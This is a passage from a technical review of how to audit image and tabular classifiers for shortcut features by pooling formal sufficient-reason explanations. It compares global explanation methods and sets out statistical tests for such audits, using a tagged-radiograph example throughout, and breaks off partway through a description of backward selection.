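| No effusion and no tag | no disease | 50 |
| Tag | disease | 40 |

The last row shows what none of the averages could: the tag is enough for a diagnosis of disease without any medical sign.

With hundreds of features, few decisions share exactly the same reason, so the auditor can count smaller sets of features that occur inside many reasons. A set can't be more frequent than any of its parts, so once a program finds that a set is rare, it can skip every larger set that contains it. The auditor still has to check whether a frequent set is sufficient by itself, because it may only be part of longer reasons.

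When several features are suspect, the auditor can count the reasons that contain at least one of them. In the college admissions example, the rich hometown has an FFA of 1/2 for both Bob and Lisa. But all of Bob's reasons contain a protected feature, compared with half of Lisa's, and only Bob's admission was biased.

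## Which other methods explain a whole model, and how do they compare?

Counting sufficient reasons across a dataset is one way to combine explanations of single decisions into a description of the whole model. Other researchers have pooled attribution maps, fitted weights or approximate rules, which take much less computation than sufficient reasons. Other methods analyse the model's behavior on all inputs at once, without explaining single decisions first.

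### Choosing a few explanations to read

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction, and SP-LIME, which is meant for judging a whole model. LIME deletes random parts of the input, runs the model on the altered inputs and fits a small linear model to the outputs. SP-LIME uses LIME to explain every instance in a dataset and scores each feature by its total weight in the explanations. It then picks a few instances whose explanations cover the high-scoring features with little repetition, and a person reads those explanations.

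"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. A LIME explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Without the headers, the classifier used the names of prolific posters instead.

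A shortcut that appears in a fifth of the data is easy to find by reading a few explanations. A rare shortcut gets a low total score in SP-LIME, so the method may never pick an instance that contains it.

LIME also deletes only what is present. On a tagged radiograph, if every combination of deletions counts equally, the fitted weights are 3/4 for the tag and 1/4 each for opacity and effusion. The 50 negative images have no tag or sign of disease to delete, so their explanations are empty, even though these are the only decisions that depended on the tag. Some shortcuts have no parts to delete. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of image patches cannot explain that model's predictions.

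### Clustering attribution maps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts attribution maps into groups so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among the pixels. The analysis has four steps:

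1. Compute a map for every image of one class.
2. Measure the similarity between pairs of maps.
3. Group the maps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. A large gap between eigenvalues suggests distinct groups.
4. Look at the images in each group and work out what their maps have in common.

They applied this to horse photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard dataset of 9,963 images, and found four groups. In one, the classifier focused on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it focused on a source tag in the corner, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. The tagged photographs probably split into two groups because the tag's position depends on the photograph's shape, and the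 clustering compares maps rather than the objects in them.

A group of similar maps provides only a hypothesis about the model, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested theirs by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs lowered the classifier's score for "horse". Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse", which shows that the classifier relied on the tag. Removing the tag barely changed the output of a neural network with similar accuracy.

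SpRAy also showed that that network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding the software added to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

These successes involved shortcuts that were common within a class and produced distinctive maps. So did a demonstration in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), where half of the handwritten zeros were red and the maps separated cleanly into a color group and a shape group. If only three images in a thousand had a tag, their maps might not form a visible group. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger datasets by projecting the intermediate result of the clustering onto a plane, but a person still has to recognise what a group means.

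### Merging local rules

If local explanations are if-then rules, a program can merge them into a short description of the model. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes arranging the rules in a hierarchy by similarity, then choosing from it a collection that covers all the original rules. The best collection agrees closely with the model and contains few, short rules.

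*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) describes two later methods by Setzu and colleagues. The first keeps the local rules that score above a threshold for generality and accuracy. The second, GLocalX (2021), repeatedly combines rules into more general ones. *CFIRE* (2025) starts from the features marked as important in each local explanation. It finds sets of features that recur in many explanations and cannot be enlarged without becoming less frequent, and builds rules that use only those features.

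Preferring short descriptions can hide a shortcut, just as pruning by coverage can. The rule "if opacity and effusion, then disease" covers all 50 positive radiographs, so a method that rewards agreement and brevity may drop the rule "if tag, then disease". The auditor can again prevent this by adding healthy images with a tag.

### Measuring a general claim

People who read a few explanations tend to generalise from them. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, developed a way to check such generalisations. The user writes a rule that states which features it applies to and what range their attribution scores should fall in. The method then measures three things:

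- Coverage is the share of all features, such as the words in a set of reviews, to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of those features whose scores fall in the stated range.
- Sharpness is high if the range is narrow, in the sense that a randomly chosen feature's score would seldom fall in it.

In one film review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.479 towards a positive verdict. A reader might infer a rule that all words more positive than "memorable" score at least as high. That rule covers 1.6% of the words in the dataset.

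| Claimed range of scores | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The original claim is almost always wrong, and the version that is usually right is not very informative. Zhou and colleagues also tested the claim that words such as "for" have scores near zero (between −0.05 and 0.05) and found that it held for only 64% of them.

An auditor could test claims about sufficient reasons in the same way. For example, the claim "the tag's formal feature attribution is at least 1/2" holds for 90 of the 100 radiographs. But someone has to think of the claim first. The software helps by displaying features that no rule covers or that violate a rule, so an unexpected shortcut might show up among the exceptions. High validity shows only that the claim describes the attribution scores correctly, so if SHAP misrepresents the model, the claim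 will too.

### Reasons for a class

Marques-Silva describes explanations that start from a class instead of an instance. A global abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class for every input that has them. In the dolphin example, gills guarantee the answer "no", and so do few teeth together with a length of 4. A counterexample, such as no gills and many teeth, is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different answer. Each counterexample must conflict with each global explanation on the value of at least one feature, because otherwise one input could match both and would need two different answers.

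For the radiograph classifier, the global explanations are the four prime implicants from which every sufficient reason comes. Because the list is complete, it shows whether the classifier relies on the tag, even if the relevant explanation applies to no image in the dataset.

The complete list can be exponentially long, and it doesn't include how often each explanation applies. {T} appears once, whether one patient in a million has the tag or half of them do.

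### Conditions that a class requires

Calautti and colleagues study conditions that every member of a class must satisfy. A condition φ is a global necessary reason for class c if

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{x} \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

Their conditions are conjunctions of simple statements that a feature has or lacks a certain value, or that two features are equal or different. The most informative condition is the one the fewest inputs satisfy. For example, the classifier is biased if "the applicant is male" is a necessary reason for getting a loan.

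For the radiograph classifier that uses the tag, the most informative necessary reason for "no disease" is "no tag". This proves that the classifier relies on the tag, because adding a tag to any image labelled "no disease" breaks that condition and so must change the label. The classifier that doesn't use the tag has no informative necessary reason for "no disease", since a negative image may lack either sign.

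A conjunction is necessary exactly when each of its parts is, so a program can test every possible part and join those that pass. With n yes-or-no features, the number of parts grows only as n². Calautti and colleagues prove that each test takes polynomial time for linear models and decision diagrams. For neural networks, each test is coNP-complete, so a solver may have to rule out exponentially many inputs. They leave the implementation and experiments to later work.

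This kind of explanation can miss shortcuts that work only in combination with other features. If the classifier were (O ∧ E) ∨ (T ∧ B), a tag on a bright image would still be enough for "disease". But some negative images have a dark tag and others have no tag, so "no tag" is no longer necessary for the negative class. No other simple statement about the tag holds for either class, so the tag would appear in the sufficient reason {T, B} but not in the necessary reasons.

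### One set of features for every input

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, look for one set of features that is sufficient for every decision. A set S is a global sufficient reason if

$$\forall \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{z} \in \mathbb{F}: \kappa(\mathbf{x}_S; \mathbf{z}_{\bar{S}}) = \kappa(\mathbf{x})$$

so that the values of the features in S always determine the class, whatever those values are. For the tag-using classifier, the minimal set is {O, E, T}, and for the tag-free one it is {O, E}.

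A single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons, but a model has only one minimal globally sufficient set. To see why, suppose that S₁ and S₂ are both globally sufficient, and that inputs **x** and **z** agree on every feature in both sets. A third input can take its values from **x** on S₁ and from **z** elsewhere. It then agrees with **x** on S₁ and with **z** on S₂, so it has the same class as both. The features common to S₁ and S₂ are therefore globally sufficient by themselves.

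Deletion thus gives the same result in any order, whereas for the tagged radiograph the result was {T} or {O, E} depending on the order. The minimal global set contains exactly the features that are necessary for at least one input. These are the features the model relies on, so one computation can identify all of them.

Uniqueness also affects how hard it is to find a smallest set.

| Model | Smallest reason for one decision | Smallest set for all decisions |
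|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |

For a neural network, finding the smallest reason for one decision means searching through many candidate sets and proving sufficiency for each. This search makes the problem Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which is believed to be harder than coNP. Finding the global set takes only n proofs. Linear models are the exception. Explaining one decision is easier for them because the input's values determine how much each feature contributes, and a global explanation has no particular input to work from.

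This advantage matters less for pooling, which doesn't need the smallest reasons. Each global proof is also hard, because the solver must show that no two inputs in the whole input space have the same values for the features in S but get different classes. The resulting set may be of little use, because it must include even a feature that affects one output in a billion. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues note that such sets often include nearly all the features.

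### Relevance on average

The obvious relaxation is to require that the set determine the class most of the time. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, start from the probability in the definition of a probabilistic reason and call it the local relevance of a set K. Global relevance is its average over all inputs:

$$\mathrm{rel}(K) = \Pr_{\mathbf{x} \sim \mathcal{D},\; \mathbf{z} \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid \mathbf{z}_K = \mathbf{x}_K)}\big[\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = \kappa(\mathbf{z})\big]$$

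The relevance of a feature set K is the probability that a randomly drawn input keeps its class when all its features outside K are redrawn. The aim is to find the set of at most k features with the highest relevance.

Suppose that the four radiograph features are independent fair coins. If the tag is present, the tag-using classifier always outputs "disease", so two images with a tag always agree. Without a tag, it outputs "disease" with probability 1/4, so two images agree with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 5/8. The relevance of {T} is therefore

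$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{5}{8} = 0.8125$$

With an opacity, the probability of "disease" is 3/4, and without one it is 1/2. Two images then agree with probability 5/8 and 1/2, so the relevance of {O} is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5625$$

The empty set already scores 0.53, and knowing the opacity alone hardly improves on that. The best pairs combine the tag with either sign and score 0.875, while opacity and effusion together score 0.625.

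Averaging also ensures that simple deletion always ends in a minimal set. Adding a feature can lower the local relevance for a single decision, but Bassan and colleagues prove that it cannot lower the global average, because gains on some inputs match or outweigh any losses on others. However, once the required relevance is below 1, the minimal set is no longer unique, and there can be exponentially many.

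#### The Fourier search

Adding the most helpful feature at each step can still fail to find the best set. If the output depends on whether two features match, neither helps by itself, so a greedy search has no reason to choose either. Koriche and Bounia avoid this with Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a weighted sum of products of features. If we code each feature and the output as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the tag-using classifier becomes

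$$f = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}t + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(o + e + oe - ot - et - oet\right)$$

The squares of the eight coefficients add up to 1. Koriche and Bounia prove that

$$\mathrm{rel}(K) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \sum_{S \subseteq K} \hat{f}(S)^2\Big)$$

where f̂(S) is the coefficient of the product of the features in S. For {T}, the sum includes the constant and the coefficient of t, which gives 1/16 + 9/16 and again a relevance of 0.8125. A set's relevance thus depends only on the coefficients of products inside it. The search has three steps:

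1. Find the large coefficients. The program decides feature by feature which ones a product includes, and estimates the total squared weight of all products that match the choices so far. If the total is small, it abandons that branch. Few branches survive, because all the squares add up to 1.
2. Discard features that have little weight in the coefficients it found.
3. Try every set of at most k of the remaining features and keep the best.

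The program only needs to run the classifier on inputs of its choice. With probability at least 1 − δ, the relevance of the set it returns is within ε of the best possible for that size. The running time is polynomial in the number of features d but includes the factor (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take, so k has to be small.

In their experiments on neural networks for nine tabular datasets, the Fourier search found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a greedy search. The difference was much larger on artificial functions where only a combination of features matters. The Fourier search succeeded in all 130 runs on these functions, while the greedy search succeeded in 7 of the 120 runs that involved at least two features. On five of the real datasets, the Fourier search took 4 to 41 minutes per run for five-feature sets, while the greedy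 search took less than a second.

The formal guarantee in these experiments was weak because ε was set to 0.35, and even the empty set has a relevance of at least 0.5. The largest gap on the real datasets was 0.004, far smaller than the guarantee allowed. With about 60 features, a run took several hours and the guarantee became trivial.

#### Why the features must be independent

The formula holds only if the features vary independently, which is often false of real data. For COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the best three features were whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offenses, and whether they are under 25. An independent distribution includes people who are both over 31 and under 25, so part of the measured relevance comes from impossible cases.

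Independence helps in a shortcut audit, though, because a feature that the classifier ignores then adds nothing, as with probabilistic reasons. The tag therefore stands out only when the classifier relies on it. On the actual 100 radiographs, {O} has a relevance of 1 and {T} only 0.83 under both classifiers. Bassan and colleagues prove that a minimal global set can be computed in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, if a dataset serves as the distribution. On these radiographs, that set would be {O} or {E}, which leaves out the tag.

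#### What a small set leaves out

An average over all inputs gives little weight to rare ones. Suppose that only 1% of images have the tag, while opacity and effusion remain fair coins. The relevance of {O, E} is then

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times (0.01^2 + 0.99^2) \approx 0.985$$

It is the best pair, and adding the tag would gain only 0.015. An auditor who asked for two features, or for a relevance of 0.98, would get a medically sensible answer. But the classifier diagnoses disease in every healthy patient whose image has the tag. The explanation can also leave out a shortcut that the model uses only for one small hospital or age group.

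Pooled whole-space reasons would reveal this tag easily, because about 74% of the images get the output "no disease" and every sufficient reason for those decisions includes the absence of the tag. The reasons show that adding a tag would change most decisions, while the relevance shows that tags are too rare to affect many decisions in practice.

A global set also omits the features' values. {T} has a relevance of 0.8125, which means that knowing whether the tag is present helps to predict the output, but we can't tell from this whether the tag's presence leads to "disease" or to "no disease".

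### Comparison

The table assumes that the features are ones a person can recognise. "Combined" refers to shortcuts that work only when several features occur together.

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Unknown shortcuts | Rare shortcuts | Combined shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled whole-space reasons | exact for each decision | a solver search per decision | yes | if the pool includes affected decisions | yes, if whole reasons are counted |
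| SP-LIME | none | many model runs per input | if a reader notices them | unlikely | poor, since weights are separate |
| SpRAy | none | one map per image, then inspection | yes | only if they form a visible group | only if their maps look distinctive |
| Merged rules | none beyond measured agreement | local rules, then merging | yes | often dropped | yes |
| ExSum | measured validity of a claim | a person writes the claims | only as exceptions | if a claim targets them | if a claim describes them |
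| Global abductive explanations | exact for all inputs | possibly exponentially many | yes | yes | yes |
| Global necessary reasons | exact for all inputs | about n² proofs | yes | yes | few |
| Exact global set | exact for all inputs | n proofs over pairs of inputs | yes | yes | names the features, not the combination |
| Fourier search | near-optimal with high probability, if features are independent | minutes to hours for 20 to 60 features | yes | no, if the set is small | yes, if common enough |

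## When is a pattern across explanations statistically sound?

Suppose an auditor computes one sufficient reason for each of 100 radiographs and finds the tag in 70 of them. That number might change with different images, another run of the search on the same images, or a model retrained on the same data. Collecting more images reduces only the error from the choice of images. *φ-Table* (2025), a proposal for reporting global SHAP results, gives a similar list for attribution scores, which can vary with the random perturbations, the background sample, the fitted model and the instances explained.

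One whole-space reason that includes the tag is still enough to prove that the model relies on it. The auditor needs statistics to say how often the tag matters and whether that is more often than expected.

### The choice among valid reasons

Deletion can return different explanations depending on the order in which it tries the features. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) notes the same of a greedy procedure from 1990 and adds that every order gives a valid result. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) tried 100 random orders on each of ten MNIST digits and reported that, for neural networks, the order can greatly change the size and shape of an explanation.

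On the radiographs, the effect is large:

| Images | Reason if T is tried first | Reason if T is tried last |
|---|---|---|
| 40 positive, tagged | {O, E} | {T} |
| 10 positive, untagged | {O, E} | {O, E} |
| 50 negative, untagged | {E, T} | {E, T} |
| Reasons that contain the tag | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Both columns come from the same model and data. With 10,000 images in the same proportions, the two frequencies would still be 50% and 90%.

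One remedy is to compute every reason for every decision, which gives the tag a mean FFA of 0.70. This takes a lot of computation, and for some decisions it may never finish. Yu and colleagues found that listing all the reasons takes far longer for some inputs than for others. An auditor who sets a time limit and drops the unfinished decisions is therefore left with the easy ones, which probably have fewer reasons.

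A cheaper remedy is to draw a new random order for each decision. On a tagged image, deletion returns {T} whenever O or E comes before T, which happens in two thirds of all orders. The expected number of reasons with the tag is therefore

$$40 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 50 \approx 76.7$$

This differs from the 70 we would expect from full enumeration, because random orders don't choose all reasons with equal probability. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* gives an example in which a model approves a loan and the reasons are {age, purpose}, {credit} and {bank}. Deletion returns {age, purpose} only if it tries to remove both credit and bank before the other two features. That happens in one sixth of all orders, although {age, purpose} is one of three reasons. Random orders favour the short reasons here. An auditor may accept that, but should say whether the audit reports the number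 from random orders or the one from full enumeration.

VeriX avoids randomness by ranking pixels according to how sensitive the output is to each. The ranking is meant to produce small explanations, and it gives the same explanation every time. But the results can still be unrepresentative, because the frequencies depend partly on the ranking.

The auditor can also report the lowest and highest frequency that any choice of reasons could produce. The lowest is the share of decisions for which the tag is necessary (here 50%), and the highest is the share for which it is relevant (here 90%). Trying to delete the tag first on every image gives the lowest frequency exactly, because the tag is then kept only if every reason contains it. Trying to delete it last gives the exact highest frequency here, but in general it can give a lower figure, as in the earlier example of A ∨ (C ∧ T), so the result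 is only guaranteed to be a lower bound on the highest frequency.

### How many decisions are enough?

If the auditor cares only about the 100 radiographs, there is no sampling error. Usually, they stand for a larger group of patients. Once the model and the rule for choosing a reason are fixed, independent images give independent yes-or-no observations of whether the reason contains the tag. This holds only if the images were not used in training. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) makes the same argument for the Shapley values of independent test cases, and adds that such inference does not account for uncertainty about the trained model.

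Suppose first that the auditor only wants to see a rare feature at least once. If the feature appears in a share p of the reasons, the probability of missing it in n reasons is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this below 5%, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which is 299 for a feature in 1% of the reasons. A convenient approximation is 3/p. It also works in reverse: if the tag is absent from 300 reasons, the auditor can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

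Estimating a frequency takes more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share p̂ of n independent observations satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05 when ε is 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40) / 0.005, which rounds up to 738. To cover m features at once, the auditor can divide the 5% risk equally among them. This replaces ln(40) with ln(40m), so the required n grows logarithmically with m.

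| Aim, at 95% confidence | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| See a feature that is in 1% of reasons | 299 |
| See a feature that is in 0.1% of reasons | 2,995 |
| Estimate one frequency within 5 points | 738 |
| Estimate 50 frequencies within 5 points | 1,521 |
| Estimate 784 frequencies within 5 points | 2,071 |
| Estimate the frequencies of all pairs of 784 features within 5 points | 3,265 |

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. The usual normal approximation requires at most 385 decisions instead of 738, but it is less reliable for rare features.

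The same 738 images are enough to estimate the range of possible frequencies. If the tag is necessary for 50% of the images and relevant for 90%, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its frequency among all patients is between 45% and 95%, whichever reasons the search returns. Most of that range comes from the choice among reasons, and a larger sample could remove only the five points at each end.

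Computing this many reasons is feasible for small models. At the speeds reported earlier for neural networks with abstraction, 738 reasons take 25 hours for MNIST and 87 days for the traffic signs. Yu and colleagues listed all the reasons for only 15 inputs per dataset, and a frequency estimated from so few inputs would have a margin of error of 35 percentage points.

The observations must also be independent. Suppose that 300 radiographs come from 30 patients, with ten images each, and that a patient's images either all carry a certain tag or all lack it. If the tag affects 1% of patients, the auditor has a 26% chance of seeing it at least once, because the sample contains only 30 independent cases. With 300 independent cases, the chance would be 95%.

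### Training the model again

The classifiers (O ∧ E) ∨ T and O ∧ E agree on all 100 radiographs, so training on these data could produce either one. The range for the tag would be 50% to 90% with the first classifier and 0% with the second. Researchers call the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that such models often give conflicting attribution scores.

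Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured which parts of training cause the conflict. They trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. In most pools they varied only one source of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They kept the models whose accuracy was close to the best in the pool. Then, for pairs of these models that gave an input the same class, they compared the features that scored highest in each model's attribution map.

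On the tabular data, models with different initial weights generally had the least overlap, while on the images, the sources of randomness differed less. For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two of the near-best models also predicted different classes.

Apicella and colleagues point out that attribution maps may not describe the models correctly, so the low overlap does not prove that the networks rely on different features. Whole-space reasons would remove that doubt, but an auditor who computed only one reason per decision would have to consider features in the same order for every model. Otherwise, some of the differences would come from the search.

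An auditor making a claim about one deployed model can take that model as given. But if the claim is that a dataset or a training method produces models that use the tag, each trained model counts as one observation, however many images the auditor explains. If ten training runs all produce models that rely on the tag, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of such runs would, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

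### What should the frequency be compared with?

The tag is relevant to 90 of the 100 decisions, but opacity is relevant to all 100. A feature can be frequent because it is legitimate, so an auditor who suspected the most frequent feature would wrongly suspect opacity. A comparison can show whether a frequency is unusual.

The developers could blank out the tag and train a second model as a reference. If this model learned O ∧ E, the tag would appear in none of its whole-space reasons, so even one occurrence in the audited model's reasons would be a difference between the two. The comparison is more informative about the legitimate signs. Opacity is necessary for 50 of the reference model's decisions but for only ten of the audited model's, because the tag is sufficient without opacity on the forty tagged images.

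With pixels, a reference model also helps to separate the audited model's behavior from effects of the search. If border pixels turn up often, as they do for CIFAR-10, or if timeouts leave many pixels in the sets, the same pattern should appear when the auditor explains a reference model with the same program and time limit.

The auditor can shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new model and compute its reasons in the same way. Repeating this shows how often features appear in the reasons when they have no real connection with the labels. If the tag appears more often in the audited model's reasons than in those of any of 19 models trained on shuffled labels, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.

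A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising images, so its decisions may depend on more features than an ordinary network's do. The baseline would then be too high. Shuffling only the tags among the images avoids this problem, because it breaks the link between tag and disease but keeps the link between opacity and disease. With either method, the auditor has to train and explain 19 extra models.

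Suppose another hospital supplies 50 images with both signs of disease and 50 with neither, and half of each group carries the tag by chance.

| | Original images | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions for which the tag is necessary | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions for which the tag is relevant | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 75% |

The frequencies change a little because the mixture of images has changed, although the model is the same. The accuracy is much more informative, because the model diagnoses disease in 25 healthy patients and {T} is the only sufficient reason for each of those decisions. So for this comparison, the auditor should look at the reasons for the errors as well as the overall frequency.

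### Testing many features

An auditor who tests 784 pixels at the 5% level should expect about 39 false alarms if no pixel differs from the baseline. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm to at most 5%, but it can miss many real effects.

False discovery control has a weaker aim. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the features that the auditor reports. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

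$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

It then reports the features with the k smallest p-values. Suppose five features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60, and α is 0.05. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure reports three features. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.01 for every feature, so it reports one.

The guarantee holds for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence. Features in sufficient reasons can easily violate this condition. For example, opacity and effusion never occur together in the reasons for negative radiographs. Dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m makes the procedure valid under any dependence. With five features, only the one with p = 0.001 still passes.

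A simpler method for permuted models is to record the highest frequency of any feature in each one and compare the audited model's frequencies with those maxima. This accounts for all the features at once, and 19 permuted models are still enough for the 5% level. It works best when the features have similar baselines, since otherwise one feature with a high baseline raises the threshold for all the others.

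*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) explains a prediction by replacing features with uninformative values and testing whether the prediction differs from what one would then expect. One of its two methods provably controls the false discovery rate but is too slow for large problems. The other is approximate but works on real datasets.

### Searching and testing on the same data

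A correction for multiple testing must count every pattern the auditor examined, including those never formally tested. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, so an auditor who looks through all of them and tests only the most striking pair must still correct for 1,225 tests. Even among 50 independent single features with no real effect, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is 92%.

Burns and colleagues tested only image regions that a person or an object detector had picked out, because an image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) object in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* that this biases the test, because the choice of regions depended on the image.

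For pooled explanations, the easiest remedy is to split the data. The auditor searches one part for suspicious features or combinations and tests the few that remain on the other. Zhou and colleagues wrote and tuned their rules about attribution scores on 300 sentences, then measured them on another 1,910. The split should keep all images of one patient in the same part. It protects only against patterns that arose by chance. If one hospital sent only its sick patients, for example, its tag will predict disease in both parts.

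### Published tests

There appears to be no published test for how often a feature occurs in pooled sufficient reasons. Any such test would have to specify how the search chooses among valid reasons, because the frequency depends on that choice. Koriche and Bounia give a closely related guarantee for global relevance, but it concerns one small set of features, not the frequencies in a pool. Statistical inference is more developed for SHAP. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) is devoted to it, and *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* proposes two tests of a feature's global importance that account for the other features.

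#### Selective inference

Miwa and colleagues developed a test for a single attribution map. When the map highlights a region of a brain scan, they test whether the average signal there differs from the average in the same region of a healthy brain's scan. An ordinary test assumes the region was chosen in advance. But the map depends on the scan, including its noise, so the highlighted region is likely to look unusual even when there is no real difference.

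Selective inference corrects for the choice of region by considering only scans for which the network would have highlighted the same region. The calculation varies the scan along a line, in the direction that changes the difference between the two averages. It then computes the p-value using every stretch of the line where the highlighted region stays the same, and only those stretches. For a scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the selective p-value was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00.

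Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, extended the method to networks that classify recordings of brain activity. On simulated data without any signal, the ordinary test gave too many false positives. Bonferroni's correction gave almost none, but it also missed many real signals because it corrects for 3ⁿ possible selections among n parts of the recording. The selective test kept the false positive rate at 5% and detected more real signals. It assumes normally distributed noise, though moderate departures from this did little harm in their experiments.

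Nishino and colleagues argue that using the same data twice is unavoidable for a map that explains one input. Pooling doesn't have this problem, because the auditor can look for a pattern in some decisions and test it on others.

Another limitation is that both tests check only whether the highlighted part of the input contains a real signal, while the auditor needs to know whether the model should be using it. A hospital tag does contain a real signal, so it would pass easily in either case.

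#### Artifacts in the data

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test the dataset instead of the explanations. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should predict the label, because its meaning depends on the context. Any word that does predict the label is therefore an artifact. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a given label, the test statistic is

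$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where p₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information. They applied this to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels, so p₀ was 1/3. Even with Bonferroni's correction for 28,000 words, they found a very large number of artifacts.

For the radiographs, p₀ is 1/2. All 40 tagged images show disease, which gives z = 6.3. But all 50 images with an opacity also show disease, which gives z = 7.1. The assumption that makes the test work for language fails here, because an opacity should predict disease. The test would also give the same results for the classifier that uses the tag and the one that doesn't, because it doesn't involve running a model.

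Gardner and colleagues also show why collecting more data does not remove bias from the collection process. Suppose that, in a two-label task, the dataset's creators reject a share r of the examples in which a certain word occurs with the "wrong" label. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share with the favoured label is 1/(2 − r), however many they collect. A rejection rate of 10% gives 52.6% instead of 50%. At the 1% level, corrected for testing 28,000 words, this small bias becomes significant after about 8,900 occurrences of the word. A significant result may therefore be due more to the size of the dataset than to the size of the bias.

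To test whether models pick up such artifacts, Gardner and colleagues gave them single-word inputs. For a model trained on SNLI, the 50 words with the highest z for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the 50 words with the lowest z. For a model trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points. They warn that single-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

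## What has pooling revealed in benchmark image and text classifiers?

Computing formal explanations for thousands of photographs is still too slow, so the closest direct test of pooling on standard image benchmarks used a weaker kind of sufficiency that can be checked by running the network once. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied it to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then examined where the sufficient pixels lay across many images.

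### Sufficient input subsets

The method comes from Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set S of an input's features for which

$$f_c(\mathbf{x}_S) \ge \tau$$

where f_c is the network's confidence in class c, τ is a threshold such as 0.99, and **x**_S is the input with a mask over every feature outside S. For images, the mask replaces a pixel with the mean value over all images. This is sufficiency against a single baseline, so it guarantees nothing about the other values that the masked pixels could take.

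Backward selection finds such a subset in two passes:

1. Try masking each remaining pixel in turn, and mask the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest. Repeat until no pixels remain.
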